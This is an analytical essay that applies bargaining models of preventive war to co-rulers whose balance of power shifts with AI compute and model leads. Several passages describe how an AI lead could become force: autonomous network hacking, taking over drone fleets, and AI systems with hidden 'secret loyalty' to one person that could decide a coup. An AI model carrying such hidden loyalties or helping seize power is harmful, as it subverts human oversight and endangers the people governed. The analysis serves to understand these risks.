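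Stealing the leader's weights closes the capability gap on the day of the theft but not the compute gap. With f = 1 and a laggard that doubles every year, the leader would need about 2.6 years to become 1.5 times as capable as the laggard again. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, transfers only part of the capability but requires only regular use of the leader's system. Shared research transfers methods, but the laggard still has to pay for its own training runs.

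Suppose copying alone would close half the remaining gap in the time the laggard takes to double without help. With f = 1, the ratio then levels off at about 1.22 instead of growing without limit. If copying works at a quarter of that rate, the ratio levels off at 1.9. With f above 1, copying at a fixed rate limits the gap only for a while, because the leader's doublings keep getting shorter. To keep limiting it, the laggard's spies would have to speed up along with the leader's research.

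Current AI companies are fairly close in capability. In October, Epoch AI's newsletter (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied one of Anthropic's top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while another Anthropic model and one from OpenAI shared first place. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best closed models had reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap was larger in cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates that the best open-weight model matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

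Kimi lags by only about three months, even though chips are distributed very unevenly. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That ratio of about seven to one is far higher than the 1.5 to 1 in the model. The comparison is rough, because many American companies share the 72% and Chinese developers can use chips in other countries. Still, it suggests that a compute lead alone does not keep a determined rival far behind while ideas and model outputs circulate freely.

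A co-ruler with his own chips could download the best open-weight model, and would then never fall more than a few months behind what the public can buy. But estimates of this lag compare open models with released ones, and the leading companies keep stronger models to themselves. A ruler who published nothing, let nobody else query his models and kept his engineers from leaving would be harder to copy than any company in these comparisons. The public figures therefore probably understate how far behind an excluded co-ruler could fall.

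### Why a three-month lag can become more dangerous

In a contest, the leader's advantage is how much more its AI can do today. That depends on both the lag in months and the speed of progress, so the lag alone doesn't measure the danger. If capability doubles every D months, a lag of L months makes the leader's AI 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower's.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, and estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag implies that they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would be about 3. If task length doubled every month, it would be 21. A co-ruler who had tolerated the same lag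 for years could therefore find it intolerable within a few months, even if he had lost no chips.

Progress could also shorten the lag. Mozilla estimated that open models were catching up with closed ones because they were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. A gap also matters only where the two rulers' systems give different results. Mozilla notes that either kind of model can handle tasks under eight hours, so if planning an arrest is a six-hour task, the ruler with the older model can plan one just as well.

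### From better AI to force

Hacking is the fastest way to turn an AI lead into force, because it requires no factory. Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cyber services to the US government and so has a commercial interest in the subject, reports in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that a leading model can now carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself, scanning the target, breaking in, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. A ruler with such a system could read the other rulers' messages, freeze their money or cut their officers off from one another.

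But weaker rulers can get dangerous hacking systems too. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that Barry places 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. Given security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, the model worked out how to attack six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A lead in hacking therefore consists mainly of finding flaws that others cannot find and repairing one's own systems first. A ruler may also lose this lead by using it, because the victims can then repair the flaw or disconnect the machines.

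How much power a lead in AI brings depends a lot on how much of the military can be hacked. Forethought warns that powerful AI could seize control of the autonomous weapons and robots that a state's military has already deployed. Human soldiers can't be hacked, so as the ruler who commands the army replaces infantrymen with drones, his forces may become stronger against foreign enemies but more vulnerable to the co-ruler who runs the compute cluster.

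Strategic advice and persuasion are harder to assess. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI podcast AXRP, Davidson describes how heads of state remove the checks on their power through years of manoeuvring, often with setbacks. Hugo Chávez, for example, spent time in prison before he won office in Venezuela. Someone whose AI could predict opponents' moves better than their own advisers could would have an edge. Within a ruling group, the people to persuade might be a few dozen commanders and ministers, so an AI system could tailor its approach to each one's debts, grudges and fears. But these people know each other, have reason to be suspicious, and might consult AI advisers of their own. Strategic advice and persuasion seem most valuable when combined with another route to power, for example in persuading a commander to keep his troops in barracks for one night.

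Weapons design could bring larger gains but takes longer. Forethought expects that advanced AI could put far more labour into military research than the whole world does today, without human engineers who might warn the intended victims. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that a small initial lead in AI might compound into a much larger one, but they consider "wonder weapons" speculative. They also doubt that AI would give one state a lasting, decisive advantage over all others, because that state would have to limit its enemies' retaliation to a level it could tolerate.

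Patell and Guest have the United States and its nuclear-armed rivals in mind. A co-ruler may only need to arrest two colleagues who work in the same city, which is easier than disarming a foreign state. The most powerful new weapons would be little help with that, since they could destroy the capital he wants to rule. A few hundred reliable machines that can hold a building and detain its occupants would be more useful to him.

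### How small a force could be enough

According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters managed to keep other forces from intervening. Davidson explains this on AXRP with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to kill one another and want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, people believe the announcement, and their belief makes it come true. Sometimes plotters succeed just by gathering the commanders in a room and telling them that they have all agreed to the coup, because none of them objects.

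This explains how a third of an army, or even a tenth, can defeat the rest. Davidson grants that such a minority would fail against a majority that knew it was united. That exception matters a great deal in a ruling group, because the ruler with the army can order his troops to resist through his own chain of command. The plotters would have to capture or silence him within the first few hours, before his units learned that he was still fighting.

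Automation could also make it harder to seize power by bluffing. Human soldiers may give in if they hear on the radio that the other side has won, even if the report is false. A drone instructed to defend the ruling council would keep defending it, so a small force would have to defeat it physically. But engineers might also program military AI, as a precaution, to do nothing when the law is unclear or the rulers disagree. Davidson points out that this would help a plotter. If 10% of the systems are secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% stay inactive in a crisis, the 10% can win.

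### Factories, testing and deployment

An AI system can design a robot overnight, but the plotter still needs motors, batteries, suppliers and a factory to build it, and has to test the machines in rain, darkness and crowds. The total wait is the months spent on design, testing and fitting out the factory, plus the number of machines required divided by monthly output.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first part takes a year and the factory then makes 500 robots a month. A force of 3,000 would be ready after six more months, while replacing an army of 60,000 would take ten more years. If a few thousand machines are enough for a coup, factory output delays it much less than it delays the replacement of an army. Better AI mostly shortens the design stage, partly by replacing some physical tests with simulation. But a plotter who skips too many physical tests risks his life on machines that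 have never worked outside a laboratory.

The cost of robots could also slow the shift from a lead in AI to a lead in power. Forethought cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It says robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. It also expects militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, unless competition with a rival pushes them to hurry.

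All of these delays protect the other rulers when one ruler has to build his own force, but they protect them much less when he can take over a force that they have built. Suppose the ruler with the army spends three years buying drones and testing them carefully, but the AI that flies them comes from the cluster. If the ruler with the cluster has hidden a loyalty to himself in that AI, or can break into the drones' command system, he could take control of the drones in an afternoon.

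## When no division of the spoils prevents a fight

The ruler with the army may realise that in a year the ruler with the cluster will be able to take over the army's drones. He could launch a preventive strike, which means attacking while he can still win because he expects to become weaker. Or he could let the other ruler pay him to keep the peace. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, worked out when even the largest believable payment is too small to prevent the strike. His result is for two sides, so this example leaves out the ruler with the police for now.

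### The best peaceful offer

The two rulers divide new spoils every year, and either can start a fight. The winner takes everything from then on. The ruler with the cluster would win a fight with probability p this year and p + D in every later year. Fighting reduces the payoff of the ruler with the army by a share d of each year's spoils, and that of the ruler with the cluster by a share r. Both rulers know all these values.

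This year's spoils are worth 1, and all future spoils together are worth X. If the rulers value a payment next year at 95% of the same payment now, their discount factor is 0.95 and X = 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19. All the spoils, present and future, are then worth 1 + X = 20.

By fighting now, the ruler with the army can expect a share 1 − p − d of the spoils this year and in every later year. That is worth

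(1 − p − d)(1 + X)

If he keeps the peace, the most that the ruler with the cluster can hand over today is all of this year's spoils, worth 1. Next year, the ruler with the cluster could get a share p + D − r by force, so nobody would believe a promise that left him with less. The most he can credibly promise is everything else, worth

X(1 − p − D + r)

The ruler with the army therefore fights if

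(1 − p − d)(1 + X) > 1 + X(1 − p − D + r)

Cancelling what appears on both sides leaves X(D − d − r) > p + d, or

D > d + r + (p + d)/X

The sum d + r is the share of the spoils that peace saves each year. The last term reflects today's one-off payment, which matters less the more the future is worth.

Suppose the rulers start with equal chances of winning, so p = 0.5, and fighting costs each of them a tenth of the spoils. The threshold is then 0.2 + 0.6/19, or about 0.23. A rise from 50% to 60% is below it, but a rise from 50% to 80% is above it.

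| For the ruler with the army | Rival's chance rises to 60% | Rival's chance rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting now | 8 | 8 |
| All of this year's spoils | 1 | 1 |
| Most the rival can credibly promise later | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Best peaceful offer | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Result | A payment can keep the peace | He fights |

In the second case, each ruler can expect 8 from fighting, while a permanent equal split would give each 10. They fight anyway because the ruler with the cluster would no longer accept an equal split next year.

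The rising ruler could demand more next year without attacking, and the ruler with the army would give in. Fearon makes this point about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. He also notes that the declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If the ruler with the army could bind himself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, he would keep his bargaining position and have no need to strike now. But next year, giving in would be better for him than a fight he would probably lose.

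### Who sets next year's terms

The threshold of 0.23 is based on the generous assumption that, from next year on, the ruler with the cluster will take only what he could win by force and leave his partner everything they save by not fighting. He might instead keep some or all of that saving.

Let s be the fraction of the yearly saving that goes to the ruler with the army. The same steps as before then give

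D > s(d + r) + (p + d)/X

With s = 1, this is Powell's condition. If the rulers split the saving evenly, the threshold falls from 0.23 to 0.13. If the ruler with the cluster keeps all of it, the threshold is 0.03, and a rise from 50% to 54% is enough to start a fight. That last case matches Fearon's model, in which the rising side makes a demand each period and the other side can only accept it or fight. For a rise to 60%, the ruler with the army would need about a third of the saving to stay at peace.

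Powell's condition is therefore sufficient for a fight but not necessary. In the model, no peaceful arrangement can last above 0.23, and between 0.03 and 0.23 the result depends on how the rulers will bargain next year. A ruler who operates the cluster can easily act as Fearon assumes, because he can change everyone's share of computing time in minutes and leave the others to accept the change or fight over it. For a ruling group, the threshold for a fight is therefore closer to 0.03 than Powell's condition suggests.

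### Cheaper fights and richer futures

If each ruler loses only 0.02 of the spoils by fighting, instead of 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.23 to about 0.07. A rise to 60% now leads to a fight, because the ruler with the army can expect 9.6 from fighting and at most about 9.0 from peace. Smaller losses make a fight harder to prevent because avoiding it saves less that could be used to compensate the side that is losing power.

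Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* gives a version with a single number, c, for the share of the spoils a fight destroys. If the rulers care a great deal about the future, the declining side fights when D(1 − c) > c. D must therefore exceed 0.25 if a fight destroys a fifth of the spoils, and about 0.04 if it destroys a twenty-fifth.

In the first formula, d is what the ruler with the army would lose in a fight today, and r is what the ruler with the cluster would lose in a fight next year. If better AI will let the ruler with the cluster seize power next year while losing almost nothing, r falls to about zero and the threshold falls from 0.23 to about 0.13, even though a fight today would be just as destructive.

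Powell's model keeps the spoils the same size every year, but advanced AI might make them grow enormously. His paper does not include growth, so this example extends his model. Suppose the spoils are ten times as large from next year on, and a fight still destroys the same share of them. X rises from 19 to 190, and the threshold falls to about 0.20. A rise to 72% now leads to a fight, whereas without growth a payment could just have prevented one.

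That change is modest, and further growth cannot push the threshold below 0.2. Growth matters much more, lowering the threshold to about 0.02, if the damage stays the same in absolute terms while the spoils multiply. This might happen if the fight wrecked some buildings but left the AI economy running. Growth also matters more if the ruler with the cluster will dictate next year's terms, because he can then add only this year's payment to what his partner could win by force. In that case, tenfold growth lowers the threshold from about 3 percentage points to 0.3.

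Powell shows that fighting is more likely when times are hard, because the rising side has less to hand over today. A state spending most of its revenue on new data centres would be short of cash just when the future looked most valuable. Loans or foreign aid would help. In the 80% case, the best peaceful offer falls short by 1.3, or about sixteen months' worth of spoils, and a ruler who could borrow that much abroad could keep the peace. But his partner would have to spend the money or move it out of reach, since the ruler with the cluster could otherwise confiscate it next year. Lenders would also want assurance that someone could make him repay.

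### The shift and the bargaining surplus

The result holds far beyond this example. Powell defines the bargaining surplus as everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by force. If either side's power is expected to shift by more than that surplus, no efficient bargain lasts.

In the worked example, each ruler can secure 8 by force, so the surplus is 20 − 16 = 4. A rise to 80% would let the ruler with the cluster secure 13.3 next year, measured in today's value. That shift of 5.3 is more than the surplus. The other ruler can insist on 8 now, so together they would want 21.3 out of 20. A rise to 60% would be a shift of only 1.5, which is less than the surplus.

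The condition uses expected values, so it can hold even if the rulers aren't sure a breakthrough is coming. An even chance of a jump from 50% to 80% counts as a rise of 15 points, which a payment can offset if later bargaining is favourable. An 80% chance of the same jump counts as a rise of 24 points, which no payment can offset. The evidence on the research feedback loop doesn't yet show whether a modest compute lead would keep growing, but rulers might fight over such a lead long before it does.

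Co-rulers would also act on their beliefs about AI, which could be wrong. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays on rivalry between states, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI determine whether they attack, regardless of what the technology can do. Inflated benchmark scores could therefore provoke a preventive strike against a rival whose lead would never have mattered much.

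The ruler who expects to decline can also be the one who is ahead today. Suppose the ruler with the cluster has an 80% chance of winning a fight now, but the others are copying his models and will cut his chances to 50% within a year. Fighting now is worth 14 to him and the best peaceful offer is worth 12.4, so he attacks. Leads among today's AI companies often last only months. In a ruling group, a lead that short could reassure the rulers who are behind while giving the leader a reason to attack soon.

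A temporary setback can have the same effect. Powell discusses a model of civil war by Fearon in which rebels fight while the government is briefly weak, because the government will probably soon be strong again and will then take back whatever it conceded. If the cluster were down for a month of repairs, the ruler who runs it would be in the government's position. His partners would know that he would soon be strong again and that they might not get another chance to fight him while he was weak.

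Powell's mechanism applies to any wasteful act, violent or not, by which the declining side secures a share. The ruler with the army might split his drones among several incompatible control systems, which would make them worse at defending the country but harder for the cluster's AI to take over. Powell finds the strongest statistical support in a nonviolent setting, American state politics, where parties that expected to lose power were more likely to adopt rules that protected their policies. He cautions that strong institutions produced those shifts in power, so the results are weak evidence about places where force decides who holds power.

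### What counts as a period

A period in the model is the time between one chance to fight or renegotiate and the next. It could be a year in one ruling group and a month in another. Shorter periods seem to make a fight easy to avoid. If the ruler with the cluster gains 30 points over a year, he gains only 2.5 points a month, which looks harmless because the threshold for a single month is about 0.20, or 20 points.

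Renegotiating more often does not solve the problem, because the ruler with the army can see all twelve months coming. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that slower shifts can also cause war if they go on for long enough. The worked example can illustrate this. Let q be the cluster ruler's chance of winning once the shift is complete, and v the present value of one unit paid at that time. By then he can secure v(q − r) of everything, while his partner can secure 1 − p − d by fighting now. Peace cannot last if those claims add up to more than 1, which means that

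v(q − r) > p + d

Here is how large a total rise from 50% has to be to rule out lasting peace, with a discount factor of 0.95 a year:

| Time the whole shift takes | Fighting costs each side 0.1 | Fighting costs each side 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23 points | 7 points |
| 3 years | 30 points | 13 points |
| 5 years | 38 points | 19 points |
| 10 years | No rise is large enough | 39 points |

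A slower shift is safer because the ruler with the cluster has more years to compensate the ruler with the army before the latter becomes weak. But slowness gives much less protection when the rulers would lose little by fighting. These figures also assume the most favourable case, in which the ruler with the army could receive all the spoils throughout the transition, so a real fight could start after smaller shifts.

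A fast shift also leaves the declining ruler little time to act. If the ruler with the army needed six months to prepare an attack, he would have to decide six months before his chances fell, probably on poor evidence.

### Reasons to fight even when power is steady

Co-rulers might fight even if their AI doesn't change, provided a surprise attack gives a large enough advantage. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Each would rather still shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Powell explains this as another power shift, since a side that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first.

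In his model, a side's probability of winning rises by f if it attacks first and falls by f if the other side does. No division is safe if 2f(1 − c) > c, where c is again the share of the spoils that a fight destroys. If a fight destroys 20% of the spoils, no division is safe once f exceeds 12.5 percentage points. If it destroys only 4%, the threshold is about 2 points. Co-rulers attend the same meetings and could arrest one another at any of them, so surprise probably helps them more than it helps most states.

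If the advantage of attacking first were enough to cause a fight, few ruling groups would survive their first year. Fearon is cautious for a similar reason. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had been living in peace with the same weapons. He expects such advantages mainly to make other disputes more dangerous. Likewise, in the worked example, if surprise is worth 5 points to each side, the growth in AI power that rules out peace falls from 23 points to about 13.

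Rulers can also prefer a fight when protecting themselves uses up too much of the spoils. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorial government. Suppose two equally strong rulers split the spoils evenly, and each spends 15% of the total on guards, secure networks and spare chips. Each has 35% left to enjoy. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the spoils and free the winner from these expenses, each would have an even chance at 80%, or 40% on average. Both would prefer to fight, even though the balance of power between them is not shifting.

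Rivalry among the rulers could also cause a foreign war. In a second model from the same paper, the faction in charge of a state chooses between war and a settlement over territory. Suppose the ruler with the army makes that choice and controls the revenue, but must leave a partner at least a fifth of it. He has a 50% chance of staying in charge in peacetime, and victory would raise it to 95%. The state has a 50% chance of winning the war, which would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. He would then reject any settlement that gave his country less than about 62% of the territory, but the enemy would offer at most 60%. If victory did nothing for his position at home, he would settle for 40%. A general whom AI is making less important might reject a settlement for the same reason.

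Some spoils seem impossible to share, such as the title of head of state. Powell argues that this is not a separate cause of conflict. Two equally strong rulers could toss a coin for the title, which would give them the same odds as a fight without the damage. But the loser would still have his weapons and could fight for the title anyway.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

Partners who deal with one another for decades often keep promises that nobody could enforce, because the quick gain from cheating would be followed by years of lost cooperation. The ruler with the cluster might keep his word for the same reason.

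Powell agrees that players who repeat an unchanging game forever and care enough about the future can always sustain an efficient bargain, and in that case his condition for a breakdown never holds. But a power shift removes the threat of punishment that kept both sides honest. When the ruler with the cluster cheats, his partner may already be too weak to punish him, or the betrayal itself may kill the partner. Fearon argues in his gunslinger example that cooperating until the other side cheats is no use to someone whom the first betrayal eliminates.

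The ruler with the police might still punish a betrayal by refusing to work with a man who had just destroyed a colleague, and so might senior officers, engineers and foreign lenders. The formula can include this lost cooperation by adding it to r, the loss from turning to force next year. If the ruler with the cluster would lose another tenth of the spoils this way, the threshold rises from 0.23 to 0.33, and a payment could keep the peace even if his chances were about to reach 80%.

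Reputation probably protects the declining ruler less as AI replaces the people who could withdraw their help, so he has another reason not to wait.

### A winner who can afford to be generous

A more hopeful objection is that AI might create enough wealth to persuade a ruler not to fight. If the spoils grew a thousandfold, the winner could give a former partner 1% of them, which would be ten times what all the rulers share today. The ruler with the army might then prefer a luxurious retirement to a fight he has an even chance of losing.

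In Powell's model this doesn't help, because each ruler wants more spoils no matter how much he already has. In the 80% case with constant spoils, the ruler with the army would need about 37% of everything from next year on to stay at peace. He could force his rival to leave him 30% at most, and only 10% if the rival kept all the savings from peace. The rival would have to make a substantial sacrifice, voluntarily giving up another 7 to 27 percentage points.

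But people's desire for money does level off. Suppose the ruler with the army only wants a safe and comfortable life, which winning would guarantee. Fighting gives him a 50% chance of that life. If he waits, he gets it only if whoever ends up in power leaves him in peace and keeps paying him, so he should wait if he thinks the chance of that is above 50%. His decision then depends mostly on trust and hardly at all on the size of the spoils.

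Trust has to last a long time, however. If there is a 1% risk each year that the winner changes his mind, the arrangement has an 82% chance of surviving for twenty years. At 5% a year, the chance is only 36%. The winner might grow more suspicious with age, or a successor might not feel bound by the arrangement. But a former partner with no soldiers and no access to the models would threaten nobody, so the winner would have little reason to harm him. A retired general with loyal followers would be in more danger.

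Some of what co-rulers want does not grow with the economy. AI could make everyone richer, but it cannot give three people the final say over the same policy, or make each of them the highest in rank. A larger pension would not satisfy a ruler who wants the state to follow his religion or ideology. If the winner can pay the others generously at little cost to himself, that is a serious argument for peace among rulers who mainly want wealth and trust one another's temperament, but a weak one for rulers who want control or fear for their lives, unless something binds the winner to his promise.

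### Does AI make fighting more expensive?

Every threshold above is lower when fighting does less harm to those involved, so much depends on how AI changes that harm. Writers on international security have debated this for states. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether the race could tempt states to go to war, either to secure AI's advantages or to deny them to rivals.

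In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let one state destroy another's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Such an attack would need thousands of steps to work the first time, with no full test beforehand. The defender could also add decoys, hide warheads or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. North Korea has a tiny economy and still deters much larger powers from invading. A state with far better AI would face the same deterrent, so war would still be enormously destructive.

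A co-ruler has no such protection, because he has no equivalent of submarines that could retaliate if his colleagues arrested him. He might threaten to sabotage the cluster, but the threat would deter them only if it could still be carried out after his arrest.

Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. If both sides can hack each other, neither can be sure its own systems will work, which should make both more reluctant to attack. These arguments apply to co-rulers who control separate bases or regions and have similar AI. They are much less reassuring when one ruler has far better hacking tools, and they hardly apply to an arrest inside a government building.

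The best reason to expect fights to be very destructive is that the main prize, the cluster, might be fragile. Suppose the cluster produces 80% of the spoils and a fight has an even chance of destroying it. The expected loss is then 40% of the spoils. If that loss were permanent, the threshold in Powell's one-number version would be about 0.67, and no shift from an even balance could reach it. But chips can be replaced, and if the winner could rebuild the cluster in two years, the loss would be only about 4% of everything at stake and the threshold would fall to about 0.04.

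So a vulnerable cluster deters patient rulers from fighting only if they could not replace it, perhaps because a foreign supplier would refuse to sell them more chips or a foreign rival would overtake them while they rebuilt. Otherwise, AI probably makes fights between co-rulers less destructive. It could help one of them find the others, cut their communications and detain them without a battle, and an automated economy would keep producing right after the fight, whoever won.

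## Dividing compute and models instead of spoils

The ruler with the army strikes because he expects his rival's chance of winning to rise from 50% to 80%. So far the two have bargained only over money and office, but they could also bargain over how far that chance rises. The ruler with the cluster could hand over some chips, give his partner a copy of the weights or cancel the next training run, so that his own chance of winning rises only to 60%. The ruler with the army would not need to trust him next year, because the ruler with the cluster would be too weak to gain much by breaking his word.

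### Trading away future strength

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) turned this idea into a formal reply to the commitment problem. In its model, two states bargain twice over territory, which both want for its own sake, and resources such as weapons, which matter only because they determine who would win a war. One state proposes a division of both, and the other accepts it or fights. If they can divide only the territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war, as in Powell's model. If they can also divide the resources, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been.

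In the worked example, a payment could keep the peace as long as the rise stayed below 23 points. The ruler with the cluster would therefore have to limit his chance of winning to about 73%, or to about 53% if he would dictate next year's terms. He can still do better under this limit than by fighting, because a fight is worth only 8 to each ruler out of a total of 20. If his partner settles for slightly more than 8, he keeps almost 12.

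States have made bargains of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was growing fast, scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones to calm its rivals. In 1951 France, West Germany and their partners put coal and steel, the industries that arm a country, under a common High Authority. It could inspect and impose fines but had no force of its own. Inspection alone would have given early warning of cheating. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because states often hold back without negotiating. He picked these examples to illustrate the idea, however, and acknowledges that arms control in the 1930s did not prevent Germany's rise.

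### Chips bring wealth as well as power

In Chadefaux's first model, states that give up weapons lose only strength, but a ruler who gives up chips also loses whatever those chips would have earned. Fearon examined this kind of problem in a 1996 conference paper, in which two states bargain over territory that also determines who would win the next war. Chadefaux reports that the two states never fight, because one side always keeps its demands small enough that the other would rather grant them than fight.

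Small demands can add up, though. If the ruler with the cluster asked for another 2% of the chips every month, his partner might reasonably give in each time to keep the peace, and end up with almost none.

Chadefaux also found that Fearon's result requires both sides to care equally about the future. Suppose the ruler with the cluster is eighty and wants to enjoy his wealth now, while the ruler with the army is forty-five. The younger man needs a large transfer of chips today to be secure for decades. The older man would lose those chips immediately and might not live to see much of the benefit. If a few extra chips make a big difference to who would win, there may be no division that both will accept. With the ages reversed, a deal is easier, because a patient ruler whose power is growing can give up a lot today and recover it later. Chadefaux cautions that nobody can directly observe how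 much a leader values the future, which makes this part of the theory hard to test.

### Copies of the weights

A ruler who gives away a copy of the weights keeps the original, which is useful when there are more than two rulers. In Chadefaux's three-player model, a state has to make concessions to a declining neighbour, but each concession weakens it against another, so it may do better by fighting the declining one. The ruler with the cluster would face the same difficulty if he gave 10,000 chips to the ruler with the police, since he would have 10,000 fewer to use against the army. Giving a copy of the weights instead would strengthen the police without reducing what he could use against the army.

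Chadefaux leaves alliances out of that version for simplicity. In a ruling group, the police and the army might well ally, and then giving a copy to either would weaken the ruler who has the cluster.

Model weights are also hard to hand over in small amounts. Chadefaux notes that some capabilities, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, can't be divided into small steps. A rising state might have only two concessions available, one too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the rising state would itself feel threatened. The rulers could get around this by agreeing on how old the shared models would be. A partner who received each new model six months late would be weaker than the ruler with the cluster but much stronger than he would be without any model. He would have to trust that each file contained the promised model, with no secret loyalty, and that later models would arrive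 too.

Rulers with identical models are still unequal if they have different amounts of compute. Suppose three rulers have the same weights, but one has 60,000 chips and the others have 15,000 each. He can run four times as many copies as either partner, and twice as many as both together. He can therefore use more AI systems to look for vulnerabilities in their networks and still have more left to fix his own. He is also the only one who could train a much better model, so their models might stay equal only until his next training run.

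### Splitting the cluster

Chips are easy to count, and rulers can divide them in almost any proportion, but large training runs need many chips working together. In a June 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Ilya Sutskever, then leading research at OpenAI, told his colleagues that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that running many experiments side by side was much less useful. His figure is a rough estimate from a time when OpenAI had about 600 graphics chips, and he was arguing for buying more. Even so, a training run that takes three months on the whole cluster would take about nine on a third of it, assuming it could run there at all.

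The earlier model of the research feedback loop shows roughly how much dividing the compute would slow research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a ruler working alone with a third of the chips does research at 58% of the speed possible with the whole cluster. Three rulers working separately would also repeat much of one another's work.

They might still be wise to accept this. In the worked example, a fight destroys a fifth of everything, so a split that wastes less than a fifth leaves more to share than a fight would. Accepting it is riskier if a foreign rival is close behind, because slower research could then lose them the whole country.

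A compromise would keep the cluster whole for training and divide only the chips that run finished models. Every ruler would get each new model on the day it was ready. This would preserve most of the training speed, but the person operating the training cluster would still have each new model first, and a few days alone with it might be enough for him to gain power over the others. They would want a technical way to stop him from using it before they receive it.

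### Skill, secrecy and the building

A ruler cannot sign over his engineers' experience the way he can sign over chips. Chadefaux accepts that knowledge, training and morale are usually impossible to transfer, but he doubts that this matters much, because they mainly multiply the value of material strength. A state with better soldiers can make up for it by keeping fewer tanks. He suggests a formula in which M is material strength and I is everything immaterial:

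power = M^a × I^(1−a)

If a = 0.5 and one ruler's engineers are four times as effective as his partner's, the two are equally powerful only when the partner has four times the chips, or 80% of their combined total. Few rulers would agree to that split. The partner might also get very little from so many chips without people who knew how to use them. This obstacle should shrink as AI does more of the engineering, since a copy of the weights would then include much of the skill.

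Secrecy is harder to deal with. Chadefaux assumes that both sides know everything that matters, but a co-ruler can hide a discovery from the others. The ruler with the cluster could hand over half his chips after secretly finding a training method that triples the productivity of the half he keeps. If he had found no such method, he would have no good way to prove it, so even an honest concession might not reassure anyone.

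Only one ruler can guard the building, but the rulers could still bargain over its location. Chadefaux counts an army's distance from the border as part of its strength, so pulling troops back is a real concession. Moving the cluster next to the army's main base would be a similar concession, because the army could reach it within minutes if the deal broke down.

A ruler's own followers may object to any of these deals. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, whose government had signed a naval treaty that many on the right and in the army regarded as treason. Engineers and officers who owed their positions to the cluster might feel the same about a ruler who gave half of it away. If that ruler died, his successor might also want that half back.

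### When the recipient becomes the danger

Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, built a formal model around Meng and colleagues' warning that a partner can also use a share of power to attack. In the model, a ruler faces an opposition that can threaten a revolt only from time to time. He can buy it off with temporary payments or share power permanently. Sharing power guarantees the opposition a minimum income in every later period, but it also raises the opposition's chance of winning a revolt. Paine calls this increase the threat-enhancing effect.

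In Chad, for example, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties, and their troops were supposed to merge into one army. Before that happened, the defence minister used his own troops to attack the government, and he won in 1982.

A simpler calculation than Paine's shows why a ruler might refuse to share. Suppose the ruler with the cluster has a 70% chance of winning a fight today, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the spoils by fighting. Fighting is then worth 60% of the spoils to him. His partner will fight unless he gets enough chips to protect himself. If those chips raise the partner's chance of winning from 30% to 45%, the partner can insist on 35% from then on. That leaves up to 65% for the donor, who does better by sharing than by fighting. If the chips raise his partner's chance to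 55%, the partner can insist on 45%, and the donor would rather fight now while he has the advantage. A promise from the partner never to use his new strength would save the deal, but nobody could enforce it, so the recipient of the chips now has the commitment problem.

Conflict can also start while the partner is waiting. If he expects a share of power soon, he may accept a payment now, which gives the ruler an incentive to keep putting him off. For some values in Paine's model, the only equilibrium has the ruler sometimes sharing power and sometimes not, while the opposition sometimes waits and sometimes revolts. In a ruling group, postponing a promised transfer of chips could likewise provoke a revolt.

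Paine does find conditions under which a transfer helps. Where rulers can easily break a deal, a stronger partner gives them fewer chances to do so. But the transfer must improve the partner's defence by more than it tempts him to attack, and the ruler must still be willing to share. The ruler in Paine's model cares about everything he will receive over his lifetime, and values staying in office only as a means to that. A ruler who feared death above all might share more than the model predicts.

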